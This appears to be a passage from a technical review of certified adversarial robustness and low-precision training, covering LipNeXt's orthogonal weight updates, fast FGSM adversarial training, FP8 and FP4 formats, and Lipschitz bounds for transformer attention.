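The certificate is also statistical, because the device must estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. Lin, Lou and colleagues used 100,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With these settings, the radius could not exceed about 3.8σ even if every copy received the same label.

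They report certified accuracy close to that of full-precision smoothing. However, their formula divides by the number of images for which the method gives an answer, leaving out those where it abstains, so the result can be higher than certified robust accuracy as defined here.

On a desktop processor, the 8-bit version took 55.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 194.4 seconds at full precision. This 3.5-fold speed-up is slightly below the four- to fivefold speed-up claimed overall. On an iPhone 11, the full-precision version took more than eight minutes per image. Murray's check needs only one or two passes through the network, but it has not yet certified anything below float32.

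## Training in 16-bit and lower arithmetic, and what robustness costs

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained certified image classifiers with up to two billion parameters in bfloat16. This format rounds eight times as coarsely as float16, in which Murray's check could not certify any images. Lower-precision formats reduce the computing resources needed for training, but a certificate that assumes exactly orthogonal weights is sensitive to small errors in them.

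### Updates that stay orthogonal

The Cayley transform calculates an orthogonal matrix from free parameters each time the weights change. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and changes the optimiser instead. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, known as the orthogonal manifold, so each update multiplies the matrix X by a rotation:

X ← X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

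The matrix A is antisymmetric (Aᵀ = −A). It is proportional to the antisymmetric part of −XᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and the Adam optimiser then rescales it. The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by a radians.

Computing the full exponential at every step would take too long. Large networks need small learning rates, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop at A² when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, at A³ when it is below 0.25 and at A⁴ when it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger updates.

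Stopping early leaves X slightly off the manifold. In the two-dimensional example, the singular values of I + A + A²/2 are √(1 + a⁴/4), or about 1 + a⁴/8. At the largest a that the first rule allows, the excess over 1 is only 0.0000002. But it is always positive, so 10,000 such updates in the same plane would increase the singular values by 0.2%.

LipNeXt therefore resets the weights at the end of every epoch by computing the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replacing X with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value back to 1. To smooth training, every few updates the optimiser also goes back to the weights it had before them and applies half of their combined change. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2% with both measures, 72.3% without the reset and 72.4% without the smoothing. The figure without the reset may be too high, because the Lipschitz constant used for those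 certificates could have drifted above 1.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

This update works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting channels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Convolutions that mix channels are less restricted, and Fourier-based orthogonal layers use this.

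A LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ( M Rᵀ S( R(X + p) ) + b )

Here X is the block's input. The orthogonal matrices R and M mix the channels at each pixel, p encodes the position and b is an offset. The shift S moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can enlarge the difference between two inputs.

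Certified accuracy depends strongly on the share of channels shifted. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, it fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without any shift. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because this loses information about where features were.

### Results on ImageNet

The table compares LipNeXt with two convolutional networks. LiResNet is trained with a penalty on an estimate of its Lipschitz constant, and BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions computed with Fourier transforms. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each of the two radii. The times are for a machine with eight H100 processors.

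| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, extra synthetic images | 86 million | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

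At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 8 points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy was more than twice as high. At 36/255, it led the best BRONet by only half a point, despite having 23 times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt used no synthetic images in this comparison, and such images had raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3 points.

Even a perturbation of radius 1 is small on ImageNet. Spread equally over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness level.

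The billion-parameter LipNeXt took less time per epoch than BRONet, which is about a twelfth of its size. The models differ in their layers, optimiser and number format, so the times do not show how much of the time saved came from bfloat16.

### Why the older networks gained less from short formats

LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues trained it in float32. Coarse rounding is a plausible cause. LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and adds a penalty on the product of these constants to the loss. Rounding makes the estimates less accurate. If they are too low, the penalty is too weak, the weights can grow, and the product can grow much faster. The format's range is unlikely to be the cause, because bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as float32 and can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Hu and colleagues did not trace the failure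 beyond the power iteration.

LipNeXt has no such estimate in its loss. Its matrices also preserve the signal's length, so activations cannot grow from block to block, apart from the small contributions of p and b. That probably explains why it trains stably in bfloat16.

BRONet has a different problem because it uses Fourier transforms, which produce complex numbers. The usual training software stores each complex number as two 32-bit numbers, which takes four times as many bits as a bfloat16 value, and multiplying two complex numbers normally takes four real multiplications. This part of the computation cannot use the fast 16-bit circuits of a modern processor. Other layers that depend on Fourier transforms, such as Cayley convolutions, have the same limitation.

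### Drift in a product of 96 matrices

A LipNeXt network with 32 blocks multiplies its signal by R, Rᵀ and M in each block, which makes 96 matrices in all. One rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%. If the largest singular value of every matrix were 1.004 instead of 1, the product bound would be

1.004⁹⁶ ≈ 1.47

A certificate computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would then overstate every radius by 47%, so a reported radius of 36/255 would be valid only up to about 24/255.

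The example is pessimistic, but not by a large factor. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, storing a large orthogonal matrix in bfloat16 raises its largest singular value by about 0.2%, which gives a product bound of about 1.2. The true Lipschitz constant should be closer to 1, because successive matrices are unlikely to stretch the same direction. Resetting the weights at the end of each epoch cannot prevent this error if they are rounded again afterwards. Using float32 both to reset the weights and to run the finished network would avoid most of it.

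Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, whose Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline, not only in the final certification. Hu and colleagues report that training in bfloat16 was stable, but they did not train the same network in float32 for comparison. The effect of bfloat16 training on clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the validity of the certificates is therefore unknown.

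### The price of an adversarial example

Adversarial training with k PGD steps needs about k + 1 forward-backward passes per weight update. Timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this rule closely. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 13.1 seconds with one pass per update, 25.4 with two and 104.9 with eight.

An orthogonality penalty requires far less computation. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 channels, 8 × 8 feature maps and batches of 128 images, it adds about 3% to the layer's forward multiplications. The table compares these overheads with others from earlier in the report. Boissin and colleagues timed the orthogonal convolutions, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed both methods on the Swin transformer.

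| Method | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty, 256-channel layer | 1.03 times the forward multiplications |
| Orthogonal convolutions, ImageNet | Up to 1.13 times the training time |
| FGSM adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 times the time per epoch |
| Gradient penalty, Swin transformer | 2.5 times the time per batch |
| PGD adversarial training, 3 steps, Swin transformer | 3.9 times the time per batch |
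| PGD adversarial training, 7 steps, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 times the time per epoch |

The methods in this table that need the least compute cannot replace the one that needs the most. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a network with a penalty and rounding but no adversarial training had only 4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by replacing PGD with a single FGSM step. For each image, their method draws a random perturbation within the budget, takes one step slightly longer than the budget and clips the result. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255 with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

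| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The rows with 0% are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, which is much like the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw with FGSM training at large budgets. It can begin within a few epochs. Running a short PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse, and training can then stop and return to the best earlier point.

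Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. But in their table, PGD training with the same time-saving measures was 4.6 points more robust, though it took more than five times as long. Their claim is better supported by comparison with older published figures, such as the 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

Part of the speedup came from mixed precision, which uses 16-bit arithmetic for most operations and 32-bit arithmetic where rounding would do harm. On ImageNet with four consumer graphics cards, mixed precision cut FGSM training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours. It cut "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, from 52.2 to 38.8 hours.

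Changing the training method saved much more time than changing the precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, switching from "free" training to the FGSM recipe cut training time by 72%, partly through fewer epochs and smaller images. Both methods reached about 43% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower with the FGSM recipe. Wong and colleagues write that mixed precision does not hurt "free" training, but they don't report robust accuracy for the same method at both precisions.

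### FP8 and FP4

Language models provide most of the evidence on shorter formats. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter language model in FP8 from the first step, but used FP8 only for the matrix multiplications in linear layers, which make up 72% of the arithmetic. The main copy of the weights, the optimiser's state and the attention calculation stayed in 16 or 32 bits.

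In a test at a similar size, FP8 raised training throughput by a factor of 1.36 over bfloat16. The graphics card used multiplies FP8 numbers twice as fast as bfloat16 numbers, but 28% of the arithmetic was unchanged, so the limit on the speedup would be 1/(0.28 + 0.72/2), or about 1.56. Validation loss rose by less than 0.004, and the estimated net gain after allowing for this was a factor of 1.34.

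FP4 needs more protection from rounding errors. The MXFP4 format stores each number as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) used this format for all three matrix multiplications of a linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

The method applies a Hadamard transform before rounding. This is an orthogonal matrix that spreads a few large values over the whole block. For example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The backward pass uses stochastic rounding, which would round 2.25 to 3 with probability 25% and to 2 otherwise, so the result is correct on average.

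On an RTX 5090, a transformer block trained in FP4 up to 1.8 times as fast as in FP8 and 2.6 times as fast as in bfloat16. Castro and colleagues estimate that a network trained this way performs like one with 64% of its parameters, but they argue that the extra speed can make up for this. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2025) simulated FP4 arithmetic for image classification in *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training*. They too found the best balance of accuracy and computation with Hadamard transforms and stochastic rounding, together with a scale for each tensor.

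If these speed-ups carried over to adversarial training, seven-step PGD would still take about 5.9 times as long in FP8 and 3.1 times as long in FP4 as ordinary training in bfloat16, down from eight times. Brau and colleagues estimate that training the leading robust CIFAR-10 network takes more than 10²¹ operations. They cite an estimate that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy would take around 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

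### Robust training in FP8 or FP4

There seems to be no published study of adversarial training in native FP8 or FP4 arithmetic. Such training would face several difficulties that ordinary training does not.

The perturbation needs a finer format than FP8. Between 0.5 and 1, the FP8 variant with 3 mantissa bits has gaps of 1/16. A PGD step of 2/255 is about an eighth of that gap, so if the attack stored the perturbed image in FP8, rounding would undo every step on pixels in that range. The attack would need a higher-precision copy of the image, just as quantisation-aware training needs a higher-precision copy of the weights. The first layer would have to accept the image copy without rounding it.

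Low-precision formats could also weaken the attack through errors in the backward pass. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so it tolerates errors in magnitude, but if a small gradient rounds to zero, the attack doesn't change that pixel. Stochastic rounding would keep the gradient correct on average but make many individual signs random. A network trained against such an attack might seem robust when the attack is computed in FP4 but fail when the same attack is computed in float32.

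Hadamard transforms would probably also remove the slight protection that rounding seems to give when many activations are exactly zero, because each transformed value combines many activations and could lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds.

The closest experiment is the speech-recognition study by Pizarro and colleagues, which did not involve adversarial training. Recognisers trained in bfloat16 tended to resist attacks best when they ran in a different format from the one the attack targeted. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that a perturbation tuned to the wide gaps between bfloat16 values becomes unstable in a finer format. This advantage holds only against an attacker who targets a single format, since the study's averaged attack defeated random precision every time.

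### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers are the networks for which short formats matter most, and their attention layers are the hardest to bound. Attention compares every token, a word fragment or image patch, with every other. It computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the queries Q, keys K and values V are each the input multiplied by a weight matrix, and d is the length of each query. The input therefore appears on both sides of a product, which makes the layer's amplification depend on the size of the input.

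Suppose there are three tokens with the values t, R and −R, and all the weights are 1. When t is 0, the first token attends equally to all three values and its output is 0. When t is slightly above 0, it attends more to R and less to −R, and its output is about t · (1 + 2R²)/3. The amplification is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

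If the inputs are bounded, the layer does have a finite constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, divide the scores by d instead of √d and measure each token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. In that norm, the constant is at most

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS values of any query, key and value. The bound is 1 if none of them exceeds 1, and 100 if they all reach 10.

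A transformer normally keeps its activations in range with layer normalisation. But this step divides by the spread of a token's entries, so it can amplify its input without limit as the spread approaches zero. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and limited the weights instead. They also replaced the residual sums with weighted averages, much as Parseval networks do.

### Limiting the weights of a transformer

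Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. If that maximum is η and weight decay first multiplies the weights by 1 − λη, the norm can never exceed 1/λ, because at that point the decay exactly cancels the largest possible update:

(1 − λη) · (1/λ) + η = 1/λ

They also developed a "soft cap" that reduces large singular values and barely changes small ones. It maps each singular value s to s − αs³, then applies s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a value of 2 becomes 1.37, while 0.5 stays at 0.50. The Parseval penalty would instead push the smaller value up towards 1.

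The table gives their results for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the network predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
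| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms limited to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Only the bound of 10 is small enough to be useful in a certificate, and the network with that bound lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took four times as much training data and produced a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. Even the bound of 10 should be treated with caution, because Newhouse and colleagues estimated norms with two rounds of iteration, and the actual norms exceeded the limit by about 10%, compared with 0.4% in the LipNeXt example.

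### What bounded activations allow

The small activations are more promising than the bounds. The largest number in the FP8 variant with 3 mantissa bits is 448, so a value of 160 fits without scaling, but 148,480 fits only if the software first divides the numbers by about 331. If the whole tensor shared that scale, every activation below about 0.3 would round to zero. Giving each group of 128 values its own scale, as in *Puro-2B*, limits this rounding to the group that contains the large value. Bounded activations would therefore make FP8 training simpler, but FP8 training doesn't require them.

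The limit on the weights may not be the only reason the activations are smaller. The baseline's activation function squares positive inputs, so an input of about 385 is enough to produce an activation of 148,480, while the constrained networks use a function that does not square. Another unconstrained baseline had a largest activation of only 1,464. But a network with the same architectural changes and no limit on its weights failed to train, so the limit does help with stability.

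The constrained transformers used FP8 for the multiplications in their linear layers. Newhouse and colleagues did not compare them with bfloat16 versions, and they leave the possible benefits for low-precision training to future work.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10, trained in float32. They compared two networks with clean accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the Euclidean budget of the attack grew. They report that training such networks in bfloat16 gave comparable results, but do not say whether this included accuracy under attack.
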